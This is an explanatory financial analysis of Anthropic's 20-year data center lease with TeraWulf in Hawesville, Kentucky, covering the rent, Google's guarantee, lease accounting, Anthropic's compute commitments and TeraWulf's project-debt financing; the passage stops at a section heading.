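# Risks of 20-Year AI Data Center Leases: Anthropic's Kentucky Deal with TeraWulf

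## The Kentucky lease and its parties

On July 6, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, signed a 20-year lease on a data center campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. The landlord is a subsidiary of TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that now builds and rents out data centers, which are buildings that supply large numbers of computers with electricity and cooling. TeraWulf (2026) put the contracted revenue at about $19 billion. This is the total rent due over the first 20 years, before the landlord's costs and without discounting later payments. The campus is still under construction. TeraWulf intends to borrow most of the money to build it, relying mainly on Anthropic's promise to pay rent to secure the loans.

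That promise has to hold until the late 2040s. Anthropic and TeraWulf were both founded in 2021, so the lease will run for about four times as long as either company has existed. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* (2026) points out that the lease assumes Anthropic will still exist in 20 years and be much bigger. A five-year lease would have been safer for Anthropic, which could then leave if demand for AI disappointed, but nearly useless to TeraWulf, because lenders will lend far less against five years of rent than against twenty.

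### Who is involved

Anthropic wants computing capacity soon and wants somebody else to pay for the building. It was private when it signed the lease. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026).

TeraWulf wants to own the campus, and for that it needs a tenant whose rent will satisfy lenders. Its founders, Paul Prager and Nazar Khan, came from a power company, Beowulf Energy, and the business began by mining bitcoin, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建*, 2026). Bitcoin mining mostly requires finding large amounts of cheap electricity, which was good preparation for leasing data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, leasing brought in $63 million of TeraWulf's $76.2 million in revenue, or 83% (Griffin,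 *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, 2026).

The Kentucky lease's $19 billion over 20 years averages $950 million a year, about three times TeraWulf's annualized revenue for that quarter. The gap should narrow before Kentucky opens, since Prager expects leasing revenue to be running at about $700 million a year by the end of March 2027, when more buildings at Lake Mariner, the company's New York campus, are due to be bringing in rent. Still, TeraWulf's market value was about $5.8 billion on November 4, and a month later the company was preparing to borrow about $5 billion for the Kentucky campus alone.

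The formal landlord is Raylan Data LLC. Cahill (2026), a law firm that worked on a $500 million short-term loan for the project in March, identified Raylan Data as the TeraWulf subsidiary responsible for the Hawesville construction. TeraWulf (2026) disclosed in a March filing that its subsidiary Raylan Finance owns Raylan Data, which is the borrower. Developers commonly put each project in its own company. Lenders to that company then have a claim on the campus and its rent, but normally not on the rest of the group.

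Google is the guarantor. On November 4, 2026, it signed a credit support agreement for each of the three buildings, under which it will back Anthropic's rent for a limited period that starts only after TeraWulf has handed over the last part of the building (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). Google earns a fee for this. 智东西 speculates, plausibly, that it also wants orders for its TPUs, the AI chips it designs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Google had earlier agreed to back $3.2 billion of the rent that Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, owes at Lake Mariner, and in return received warrants (rights to buy shares at a preset price) worth about 14% of TeraWulf.

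The last party will be the investors who buy the bonds. As of December 4, 2026, the bond sale was still in preparation. The investors will want their money back, plus enough interest to compensate them for the risk of not being repaid.

### Terms and timetable

TeraWulf announced a single lease in July. By November it was describing leases across three buildings, with a combined critical IT load of about 401 megawatts (MW). Critical IT load is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead, and is the usual measure of how much data center capacity a tenant has rented.

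Rent starts separately for each data hall, a room that holds computers. Each building contains several halls, and each hall has its own commencement date, when TeraWulf hands it over and its rent begins. Lake Mariner, another TeraWulf site, illustrates the process. In early November the tenant had equipment installed and powered up in two of the four halls in one building, and TeraWulf expected rent on those two shortly. The other two halls were still to come and were earning no rent.

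| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | TeraWulf buys the Hawesville site |
| March 2026 | Raylan Data arranges the $500 million short-term loan |
| July 6, 2026 | Anthropic signs the lease |
| November 4, 2026 | Google signs its three credit support agreements |
| December 2026 | TeraWulf prepares to sell bonds |
| Late 2027 | First halls due; first rent |
| Second quarter of 2028 | Last halls due |
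| 2047–2048 | Initial term ends |
| 2057–2058 | Latest end, if Anthropic renews twice |

The delivery dates in the table come from November, when TeraWulf was aiming for late 2027 through the second quarter of 2028. In July it had expected the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and the full 401 MW "by early 2028". TeraWulf presented the dates as unchanged, and the new ones fit the original range if April counts as early in the year, but they have moved toward the late end of it.

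Anthropic can extend the lease twice, by five years each time. Only Anthropic can make that choice, so TeraWulf's lenders cannot rely on it. TeraWulf (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that contracted revenue would be up to about $33 billion if Anthropic takes both extensions. The extensions would add about $14 billion, or $1.4 billion a year, whereas ten more years at the average rent of the first twenty would add $9.5 billion. The rent must therefore be much higher by the late 2040s than at the start. The figure also suggests that the parties have already agreed on the rent for the extra years, or on a formula for it.

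### The smelter site

The campus, which TeraWulf calls Justified Data, stands on the grounds of a former Century Aluminum smelter. Smelting aluminum takes enormous amounts of electricity, and TeraWulf bought the site mainly for its electrical equipment. Khan said in Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* that the plant drew roughly 480 MW around the clock for forty years, over five independent transmission lines. Those lines and a working substation are still there. The site covers 790 acres, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026), and TeraWulf considers more than 250 of them buildable.

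TeraWulf can draw up to about 480 MW from the grid and has promised Anthropic 401 MW of it for computers. That leaves at most 79 MW for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, or about 20% of what the computers use. The present connection has no obvious room for a sizable second tenant.

TeraWulf paid the seller $200 million in cash plus a 6.8% stake in the subsidiary it set up to develop the campus. The stake is non-dilutive, so it does not shrink when TeraWulf puts in more money. TeraWulf reported a total of about $301.9 million, including the stake and transaction costs. That is roughly $0.75 million per megawatt for 401 MW, compared with the $10 million to $12 million per megawatt that TeraWulf expects construction to cost.

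Whether $302 million was cheap depends on what the alternative looks like, and TeraWulf happens to own an example. At Muskie, its other Kentucky site, the first 500 MW of electricity should begin to arrive in 2028. The next 500 MW requires new generation, and the local utility's proposed gas plant is not due until 2031, though TeraWulf hopes to get some of that power in 2029. Anthropic would have had trouble getting 401 MW by mid-2028 on a bare field. (A ready grid connection does not settle everything. Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, noted that the Hawesville site had drawn pushback.)

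### What the rent pays for

Anthropic gets the use of buildings, a power supply and cooling for its $19 billion in rent. TeraWulf has to provide the transformers, switchgear, backup generators and cooling plant. Anthropic has to buy the chips, or rent them from someone else, and install them in the halls.

The split matters because the facility and the computers in it age at different speeds. Large technology companies typically write off AI hardware over five or six years, so a 20-year lease will outlast three or four sets of chips. Anthropic is committing to a powered site without knowing what computers it will run there for most of the term.

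Under a cloud contract, by contrast, the cloud company owns and runs the chips and sells the customer computing time, either by the hour or as a reserved block for some years. If better chips appear, the customer can leave when the contract ends, and the cloud company is left with the old ones. The customer pays extra for that flexibility and doesn't have to manage electrical equipment such as transformers.

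Anthropic could also have bought or built a campus. An owner pays upfront and keeps whatever the building is worth at the end. If it no longer needs the campus in year six, it can sell, whereas a tenant would still owe fourteen years of rent unless the lease provides a way out. But a tenant keeps its cash, and the landlord bears the risk of what an aging data center in western Kentucky will be worth in 2048. TeraWulf's estimate implies a construction cost of $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion. Anthropic could have found that much money, but it presumably preferred to spend it on chips.

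Leases also differ in who pays the running costs. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. In a data center, the tenant usually pays for electricity as well. Under a gross lease, the landlord pays these costs out of the rent. Many contracts fall between the two.

The difference is large for a data center. A campus drawing 480 MW all year uses about 4.2 million megawatt-hours. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the bill is $210 million, or 22% of the average yearly rent in Kentucky. If Anthropic pays that bill separately, most of the $19 billion is available to repay debt. If TeraWulf pays it, more than a fifth of the rent goes to electricity before lenders are repaid, and TeraWulf also bears the risk of rising electricity prices.

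### Credit ratings

Much in the Kentucky deal depends on credit ratings, which are published opinions on how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. The main agencies are S&P, Fitch and Moody's. S&P and Fitch grade borrowers from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and below, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Moody's equivalent grades are Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B and Caa, with the numbers 1 to 3 for finer steps.

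Debt rated BBB- or Baa3 or higher is investment grade. Debt rated below that is called high-yield or junk, and Bloomberg's *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025) gives its typical range as BB to CCC. This cutoff matters more than the other rating steps because many insurers and pension funds have rules that limit how much debt they can hold below it. A borrower rated just below the cutoff has fewer lenders to choose from and pays more interest.

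Rating agencies grade individual bonds as well as companies, and a bond's grade can differ from its issuer's. For example, in October 2025 TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds for Lake Mariner, with Google guaranteeing part of the tenant's rent. Moody's still rated the bonds Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Both ratings are two steps below investment grade, and the bonds pay 7.75% interest. Google's backing clearly helped, since investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, but the agencies did not rate the bonds like Google's own debt. One likely reason is that much of Lake Mariner was unfinished, and a promise to cover rent is worth little before any rent is due.

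Discussions of credit ratings in the Kentucky deal may refer to Google, Anthropic or the new bonds. In July TeraWulf announced that it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the lease, meaning the eventual guarantor, Google, which it did not name. Google's guarantee ends once Anthropic itself reaches specified investment-grade ratings, and Blackstone, a large investment firm, has told investors that this may not happen immediately after the listing. The new bonds were unrated on December 4, though Faisal described them as high-yield.

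### What TeraWulf has disclosed

US-listed companies generally have four business days to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of a contract this important. TeraWulf filed in July, and Quartz (2026) used the filing to report the lease's two renewal options. The SEC lets companies redact commercially sensitive details from published contracts, and landlords rarely disclose their prices voluntarily.

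What TeraWulf has made known is the outline: the length, the capacity, the total rent, the options and the phased start. Its July and August releases, and the accounts by Quartz and Data Center Frontier, leave out a good deal that a lender would ask about first:

- The rent in any single year, and how fast it rises. Data Center Frontier mentions escalators (built-in increases) but gives no rate.
- Whether the lease is triple-net, gross or a mixture.
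- What TeraWulf owes Anthropic if a hall is late, and whether Anthropic can walk away after some cutoff date.
- Whether Anthropic may sublet halls it does not need, or pass the lease to another company.

The terms on delays will matter first. Google owes nothing on a building until its last hall opens, and if Anthropic has the right to cancel over delays, TeraWulf's lenders could be left with a half-built campus and no tenant.

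## What Anthropic has committed to pay

The $19 billion is the sum of every rent payment over 20 years, and Anthropic will pay much of it in the 2040s. The same obligation can also be described by one year's rent, the present value of all the payments, or the liability in Anthropic's accounts. That liability was zero in December 2026, so it matters which figure a source uses.

### Rent and present value

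The rent averages $950 million a year. Landlords usually quote data center rents per kilowatt of critical IT load per month, and the average rent for these 401,000 kilowatts is about $197 by that measure.

The real rent will start lower and rise, but neither company has published the rate of increase. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the prospectus for selling shares to the public, that some of its power and data center arrangements run for 20 years "with annual escalators", according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The base case assumes a rise of 3% a year, which is reasonable for a long lease. Rent would then be about $707 million in the first year, $950 million in the eleventh and $1.24 billion in the twentieth, with the total still at $19 billion.

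By TeraWulf's figures, the two extensions would bring in about $14 billion in years 21 to 30. If the rent rises at a steady rate for all thirty years, it rises about 2.7% a year, though anything from 2% to 3.4% would fit because the published totals are rounded. An increase of 3% a year is therefore compatible with what TeraWulf has disclosed, but the extensions may well have their own pricing, in which case this calculation would not show how fast the rent rises.

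Present value adjusts for the fact that later payments cost less. At a 7% interest rate, Anthropic could set aside 26 cents today to pay a dollar of rent in 20 years. For a rent that starts at R and grows at rate g for n years, discounted at rate r, the formula is:

PV = R ÷ (r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^n]

With R at $707 million, g at 3%, r at 7% and n at 20, the result is about $9.4 billion. The 7% rate is a judgment, supported by the yield on TeraWulf's first project bond, which Patrick Fleury, the company's chief financial officer, put at about 7%, as Faisal reported.

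| | Level rent | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 20 years | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| First year's rent | $950 million | $707 million |
| First year, per kilowatt per month | $197 | $147 |
| Twentieth year's rent | $950 million | $1.24 billion |
| Present value at 5% | $11.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Present value at 7% | $10.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Present value at 9% | $8.7 billion | $8.0 billion |

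The discount rate affects these values more than the escalator does. The values assume that Anthropic pays at the end of each year, and they are calculated as of the day the rent starts. In December 2026, that day was still more than a year away for most of the campus, so discounting to December 2026 lowers the base case to about $8.7 billion.

### The liability in the accounts

Under ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases, a tenant puts a lease on its balance sheet on the commencement date. Before that, the tenant only has to describe a significant lease in the notes to its accounts. (An exception covers tenants who control a building during construction, but nothing public suggests that it applies in Kentucky.) Each data hall has its own commencement date, so Anthropic will record the liability in stages.

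The liability is the present value of the remaining rent. Accountants discount the rent at the interest rate implicit in the lease or, if the tenant can't determine that rate, at the rate the tenant would pay to borrow a similar sum against collateral over a similar period. The calculation includes fixed annual increases but not electricity bills that vary with use, and it counts the extension years only if the tenant is reasonably certain to take them. Anthropic will also record an asset of about the same size for its right to use the buildings.

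At a borrowing rate of 7%, the base case would put a liability of about $9.4 billion on Anthropic's balance sheet once the last hall opens. At 5%, it would be $11.3 billion, because a lower borrowing rate makes Anthropic's reported debt to TeraWulf larger.

The liability also shrinks slowly. In the first year, interest at 7% on $9.4 billion comes to $660 million, so a rent payment of $707 million reduces the balance by only $47 million. After ten years Anthropic would have paid $8.1 billion in rent and still have a liability of $7.5 billion.

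As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had committed about $321.4 billion to leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. That total excludes the Kentucky lease, which Anthropic signed on July 6. The balance sheet leaves out nearly all of these commitments, which are disclosed in the notes to the financial statements.

### The cost of the chips

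Anthropic's rent on a data hall starts even if the hall has no computers in it. If the whole campus were open and still empty, the base-case rent would be about $1.9 million a day.

*Anthropic si pronajal datacentrum na 20 let*, Nová's July 2026 article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, puts computing equipment at about half of total investment in projects like this one. That looks too low for a campus full of AI chips. TeraWulf plans to spend about $5 billion from bonds and $1 billion of its own equity on the buildings and their power supply, or about $15 million per megawatt. The computers would make up half of the total only if they also cost about $15 million per megawatt.

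Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, charges far more than that. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products account for about $35 billion. At $35 million per megawatt, filling the Kentucky campus once would cost $14 billion, or 70% of a $20 billion total. Huang had an interest in giving a high figure, the figure is more than a year old, and Anthropic may use cheaper chips. But the price would have to fall by more than half for Nová's estimate to be correct.

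Over 20 years Anthropic would need three or four sets, which at Huang's price would cost $42 billion to $56 billion, more than twice the $19 billion in rent. But Anthropic has not committed to buying them, and its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments."

Anthropic often leases the chips too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a special-purpose company that bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. The news site Forkast puts Anthropic's total chip-lease debt of this kind at $71 billion, almost four times the total rent in Kentucky. Anthropic's leases on Broadcom equipment run for five years, so it will have several chances to cut its spending on computers before it can stop paying for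 the Kentucky buildings.

Anthropic may also have to pay electricity costs and Google's fee in addition to rent. Griffin reported that Fleury said TeraWulf can recover the cost of Google's support from the tenant. Neither company has published the amount.

### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic can easily afford the Kentucky rent if that is considered alone. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, so the first year's rent in the base case equals about four days' revenue. The same rent would have taken a much larger share of revenue a year earlier, when Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or $15 million a day.

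| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $42 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

The 2025 figures come from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relays Reuters' reporting on a draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the next three months.

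Anthropic's net losses came mostly from an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and it had to record the increase as a loss. This charge made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. The business still generated $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

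The operating loss is a better indicator of the company's ability to pay rent. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts. This statement is the best available evidence of why a company would sign a 20-year lease.

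Anthropic then went public, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Those shares account for the widely quoted $81 billion, but some of them belonged to existing shareholders. The banks running the sale also bought all 147 million additional shares they had an option on. When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds to the company of about $91.6 billion before fees. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom.

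Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit on September 30. The share sales added $117.6 billion, bringing the total to roughly $264 billion, less fees and whatever it has spent since September. That is enough to pay for the whole Kentucky lease almost fourteen times.

### Everything else it has promised to buy

TeraWulf, however, is only one of many companies Anthropic has committed to pay. In its amended prospectus of November 10, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The Kentucky lease is about 2% of that. Earlier totals were lower, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. The draft that Reuters saw in September listed $518 billion, which covered only six partners. The first public version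 in October left the overall total blank, and the amendment of November 2 gave it as $895.4 billion.

Anthropic must pay much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft on those terms, though Anthropic pays only as each company delivers. The total will probably grow. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced a venture with Anthropic and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to build more data centers and lease them to Anthropic long term.

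Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, a little over 1% of what it has promised to spend. It has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

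Nová wrote in July that, according to documents filed with the SEC, Anthropic would cover its payment commitments mainly with future funding from investors. Anthropic's prospectus was still confidential then, so she was presumably relying on someone else's filing, perhaps TeraWulf's. In the prospectus, which became public later, Anthropic instead wrote that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

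That sentence is a warning in a list of risks, not a funding plan. The timing of the payments is more informative. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. At the third quarter's pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and it also has to pay salaries and other costs. If revenue didn't grow, Anthropic would have to spend some of its investors' money in the first year. It already has enough of that money to get through 2027 without raising more.

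Anthropic's committed payments total $451.6 billion through the end of 2030. After subtracting the $264 billion, about $187 billion remains, or $44 billion a year, before any other expense. Anthropic could conceivably cover that from its present revenue, but it would enter 2031 with no cash left and about $449 billion of commitments still to come. Nová's claim fairly described a company that had lived on investors' money for years. It is about half right for the late 2020s, but most of the Kentucky rent falls due in the 2030s and 2040s, when the money can plausibly come only from customers.

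Anthropic disclosed that some of its cloud providers and chip partners have also funded or supported part of its build-out. Google, for example, guarantees some of Anthropic's rent in Kentucky. It also sells Anthropic computing capacity and owns its shares. This support makes the money easier to raise, but if Anthropic got into trouble, several of its backers would be in trouble at the same time.

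Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. That is reassuring if the forecasts are reliable. Anthropic has admitted to underestimating its computing needs in the past, which is the opposite error from overestimating demand. Its commitments are also far larger now than when Amodei spoke.

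### Ways out of the lease

Some of Anthropic's contracts are easy to leave. It rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, which is more than the Kentucky lease costs in an average year, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic cancelled, it would owe SpaceX about $3.75 billion for the notice period. If it left the Kentucky lease early, it would owe rent for the rest of the 20 years, unless the lease contains one of the usual exit clauses.

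The mildest of these is subletting. Anthropic would rent some or all of the halls to another company while still owing TeraWulf the full rent. In the base case, the rent in year eleven is $950 million. If the market rent were 20% lower, a subtenant for the whole campus would pay $760 million, and Anthropic would lose $190 million that year instead of the full $950 million. Anthropic could get a similar result by keeping the halls and selling computing time on its own machines.

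Under an assignment, a new tenant takes over the lease. Landlords usually insist on approving the new tenant, and they often keep the old one liable if the new one fails to pay. TeraWulf's lenders would care a great deal about who the new tenant was, and so would Google, which agreed to back Anthropic's rent and might not want to back an unfamiliar company's. Assignment would be easier if another company bought Anthropic, because leases commonly let a buyer of the whole business take over the lease.

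A termination option lets the tenant leave early for a fee. Lenders dislike these options, and when they accept one, they want the fee to cover at least the outstanding debt. A landlord would ask for more, to make up for the months without a tenant. Ten years in, the remaining rent in the base case has a present value of $7.5 billion, so a fee of several billion dollars would be unsurprising. Whether Anthropic has a termination option in Kentucky is not public, nor are its rights to sublet or assign the leases. The three buildings have separate leases, which may make it easier to give up one building and keep the others.

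(Anthropic could also simply stop paying, or go bankrupt, but that is a default and not an exit option.)

A fixed rent can also work in the tenant's favor. Suppose market rents start at the same $707 million but rise 6% a year while Anthropic's rent rises 3%. In year eleven, a new tenant would pay about $1.27 billion for a campus that costs Anthropic $950 million. Anthropic would save more than $300 million that year and $900 million in year twenty. If general prices also rise 3% a year, the base-case rent stays flat in real terms. The lease can't protect Anthropic from higher chip prices, though, and chips are most of the cost.

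The two renewal options extend this protection to 30 years. If the price of the extra decade is already set at around $14 billion, as TeraWulf's totals suggest, Anthropic can renew if market rents are higher, and otherwise leave or threaten to leave to get a discount. TeraWulf would then have to weigh the discount against the value of an aging data center without the tenant it was built for.

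## How TeraWulf borrows against the lease

In the first half of 2026, TeraWulf reported $78.8 million of revenue and $123.5 million of interest expense. A company with those results could not normally borrow another $5 billion against its own business. TeraWulf hopes to borrow it as project debt, where a subsidiary that owns a single project takes out the loan, secures it with the project and repays it from the project's income. The lenders rely on Anthropic's rent and are much less concerned with the rest of TeraWulf.

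### From lease to loan

TeraWulf first puts the campus into companies that do nothing else. One is Raylan Data, the borrower on the March loan. TeraWulf's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) also names an affiliate, Justified DataPower, which guarantees the loan. The agreement calls it the "Real Estate Guarantor", so it presumably owns the land. TeraWulf has not named the issuer of the new bonds, but it will probably be one of these companies or a closely related one.

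The separation protects the project's lenders as well as the rest of the group. If TeraWulf goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to Kentucky, its other creditors can't easily take the campus, because the project's lenders come first.

Next, the subsidiary pledges what it owns. TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner bonds are the best guide to what investors will expect. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025) lists the security:

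- first-priority liens on the subsidiaries' assets (a lien lets a lender take property if the borrower doesn't pay, and first priority puts that lender ahead of the others)
- the ownership interests in the subsidiaries
- a lockbox account belonging to the tenant, Fluidstack

The ownership interests may be the most useful of these, because a data center is worth little without its power contract, permits and lease, and a lender that takes over the company gets all of them at once. A lockbox is a bank account that the lenders control. The money typically goes to running costs first, then to interest and principal, and the owner gets the rest.

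The March loan agreement also limits the freedom of the borrower, Raylan Data, to sell assets, borrow more, pledge the same property to someone else or pay money out to its owner. With those limits set, the lenders' main decision is how much to lend.

### How much debt the rent can carry

Lenders answer it mostly with the debt service coverage ratio:

Coverage = (rent − landlord's costs) ÷ (interest + principal due in the same year)

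A ratio of 1 means that the project can just pay its debts, with nothing to spare. To find the bottom half of the fraction for a loan of size D, repaid in n equal yearly payments at interest rate r, the formula is:

Yearly payment = D × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

If TeraWulf borrows $5 billion for 20 years at 7.75%, the rate on the Lake Mariner bonds, it pays about $500 million a year, including $388 million of interest in the first year. Base-case rent in that year is $707 million. If the landlord's costs take 15% of the rent, about $601 million remains, and the ratio of remaining rent to the loan payment is 1.2.

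The 15% is an assumption, but TeraWulf's figures for Lake Mariner support it. TeraWulf (2025) told investors that a ten-year agreement there would bring in about $670 million of revenue a year and leave more than $565 million after operating costs, so those costs would be no more than 16% of revenue.

At a ratio of 1.2, the project has about $101 million to spare in its first year. The rent is fixed by contract, so if Anthropic pays, the landlord's costs would have to almost double before TeraWulf missed a payment. By the usual standards of project lending, 1.2 is still thin for a campus with one tenant. The ratio depends heavily on the terms of the loan:

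| Amount borrowed | At 6.25% | At 7.75% | At 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | 1.93 | 1.72 | 1.57 |
| $4 billion | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| $5 billion | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| $6 billion | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

TeraWulf could handle a higher interest rate than expected more easily than a much bigger loan. Each extra $1 billion borrowed at 7.75% adds about $100 million to the yearly payment, while an extra percentage point of interest on $5 billion adds less than $40 million.

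These ratios are for the first full year, when coverage is lowest. With rent rising 3% a year and payments fixed, coverage would reach about 1.6 in year ten and 2.1 in year twenty. If the lenders instead let payments rise with the rent, coverage on the same $5 billion would start higher, at 1.5, and stay there. But the first payment would be only $400 million, barely more than the interest, and after ten years TeraWulf would still owe $4.1 billion, compared with $3.4 billion under equal payments.

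The ratio also depends on lease terms that neither company has published. If the rent were a level $950 million from the start, first-year coverage would be 1.6. If instead TeraWulf had to pay for electricity out of the rent, at the $210 million a year estimated earlier, coverage would fall below 0.8 and no prudent lender would provide $5 billion. The size of the planned borrowing is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic pays for the power.

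### The money raised so far

In March 2026 TeraWulf had no tenant for its Hawesville site and could borrow only a limited amount for a short time. That month Raylan Data arranged a bridge loan, meant to last only until longer-term financing arrived. The 364-day loan provided up to $500 million in stages, at an interest rate 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for short-term dollar loans.

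Without a lease to rely on, the lenders also wanted commitments from the parent company. TeraWulf and Raylan Data had to keep $100 million in combined liquidity, and the agreement limited how much TeraWulf could borrow. Raylan Data drew $100 million, which TeraWulf repaid by the end of June. The fees were $7.25 million, which is a lot for a $100 million loan that lasted a few months at most, but they also paid for the right to draw another $400 million.

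TeraWulf raised the repayment money by selling shares. TeraWulf's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) describes the company as still "in discussions with potential customers" for the site in April, but demand for the shares was strong enough that it increased the sale from $800 million to $900 million (TeraWulf, 2026). The banks then took up their option on extra shares, bringing the total to 54.5 million shares at $19 each. The sale raised $1.04 billion, or about $1.01 billion after the banks' discount. TeraWulf said it would spend the money on building in Kentucky, repaying the bridge loan, buying more sites and general purposes.

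TeraWulf also agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in a data center venture in Abernathy, Texas, for about $530 million. Fluidstack owns the rest. TeraWulf had valued the stake at $424 million in its June accounts, so the price looks good. The venture had $1.3 billion of its own 7.25% bonds due in 2030, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025). Prager described the sale as a way to move money into larger projects that TeraWulf controls. By selling, TeraWulf gives up its share of the Texas rent.

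The share sale and the Abernathy stake total about $1.5 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion of equity planned for Kentucky. In November, Prager said TeraWulf had all the equity it needed under its current plan, as Griffin reported. That is credible, although the company is also adding sites in other states and may want to spend the same money on them.

The debt plan has changed more. A few days after Anthropic signed the lease, *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, described a plan to borrow about $3.5 billion, partly through high-yield bonds and partly through a leveraged loan. Leveraged loans go to companies with low credit ratings or heavy debts, and the banks that arrange them usually sell them on to investors. TeraWulf had never raised one. Fleury expected Morgan Stanley to lead.

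By December the plan was for about $5 billion of high-yield bonds and about $1 billion of equity. Two accounts of the Financial Times story, one by Faisal and the other The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026), don't mention a leveraged loan. According to Faisal, July's $3.5 billion covered only the first phases of the campus, so the two totals are not directly comparable. If it had covered the whole campus, the increase to $5 billion of debt would have lowered first-year coverage at 7.75% from 1.7 to 1.2.

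The $6 billion total is well above TeraWulf's construction estimate of $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion. Interest probably explains a good part of the gap. At 7.75%, $5 billion of bonds would cost $388 million a year in interest, and most of the halls will earn no rent until 2028. TeraWulf would owe more than $500 million of interest before the last halls open, and developers usually borrow that money at the start and set it aside. The site, at about $302 million, might account for some of the rest, as might fees and reserves against overruns.

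As of December 4, the sale was due to launch within days, and the bonds had no rating, price or published maturity. The News International reported that TeraWulf had structured the sale around the expectation that Anthropic would soon earn an investment-grade rating. In October KBRA, a smaller rating agency, had Anthropic at BB+, one step below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). However, KBRA relied on selected company data, and the three larger agencies may be stricter.

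Other deals give a rough idea of the interest rate TeraWulf might pay. *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer sold bonds in June at a yield of 6.25% against a 15-year Amazon lease. By October, lenders to an Anthropic-backed project in Norway were demanding high interest rates, according to *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026). Anthropic is a weaker tenant than Amazon and the market has become more nervous, so 6.25% would be a good rate for TeraWulf. On $5 billion repaid over 20 years, a rate of 7.75% would cost it another $55 million a year.

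### Debt that falls due before the lease ends

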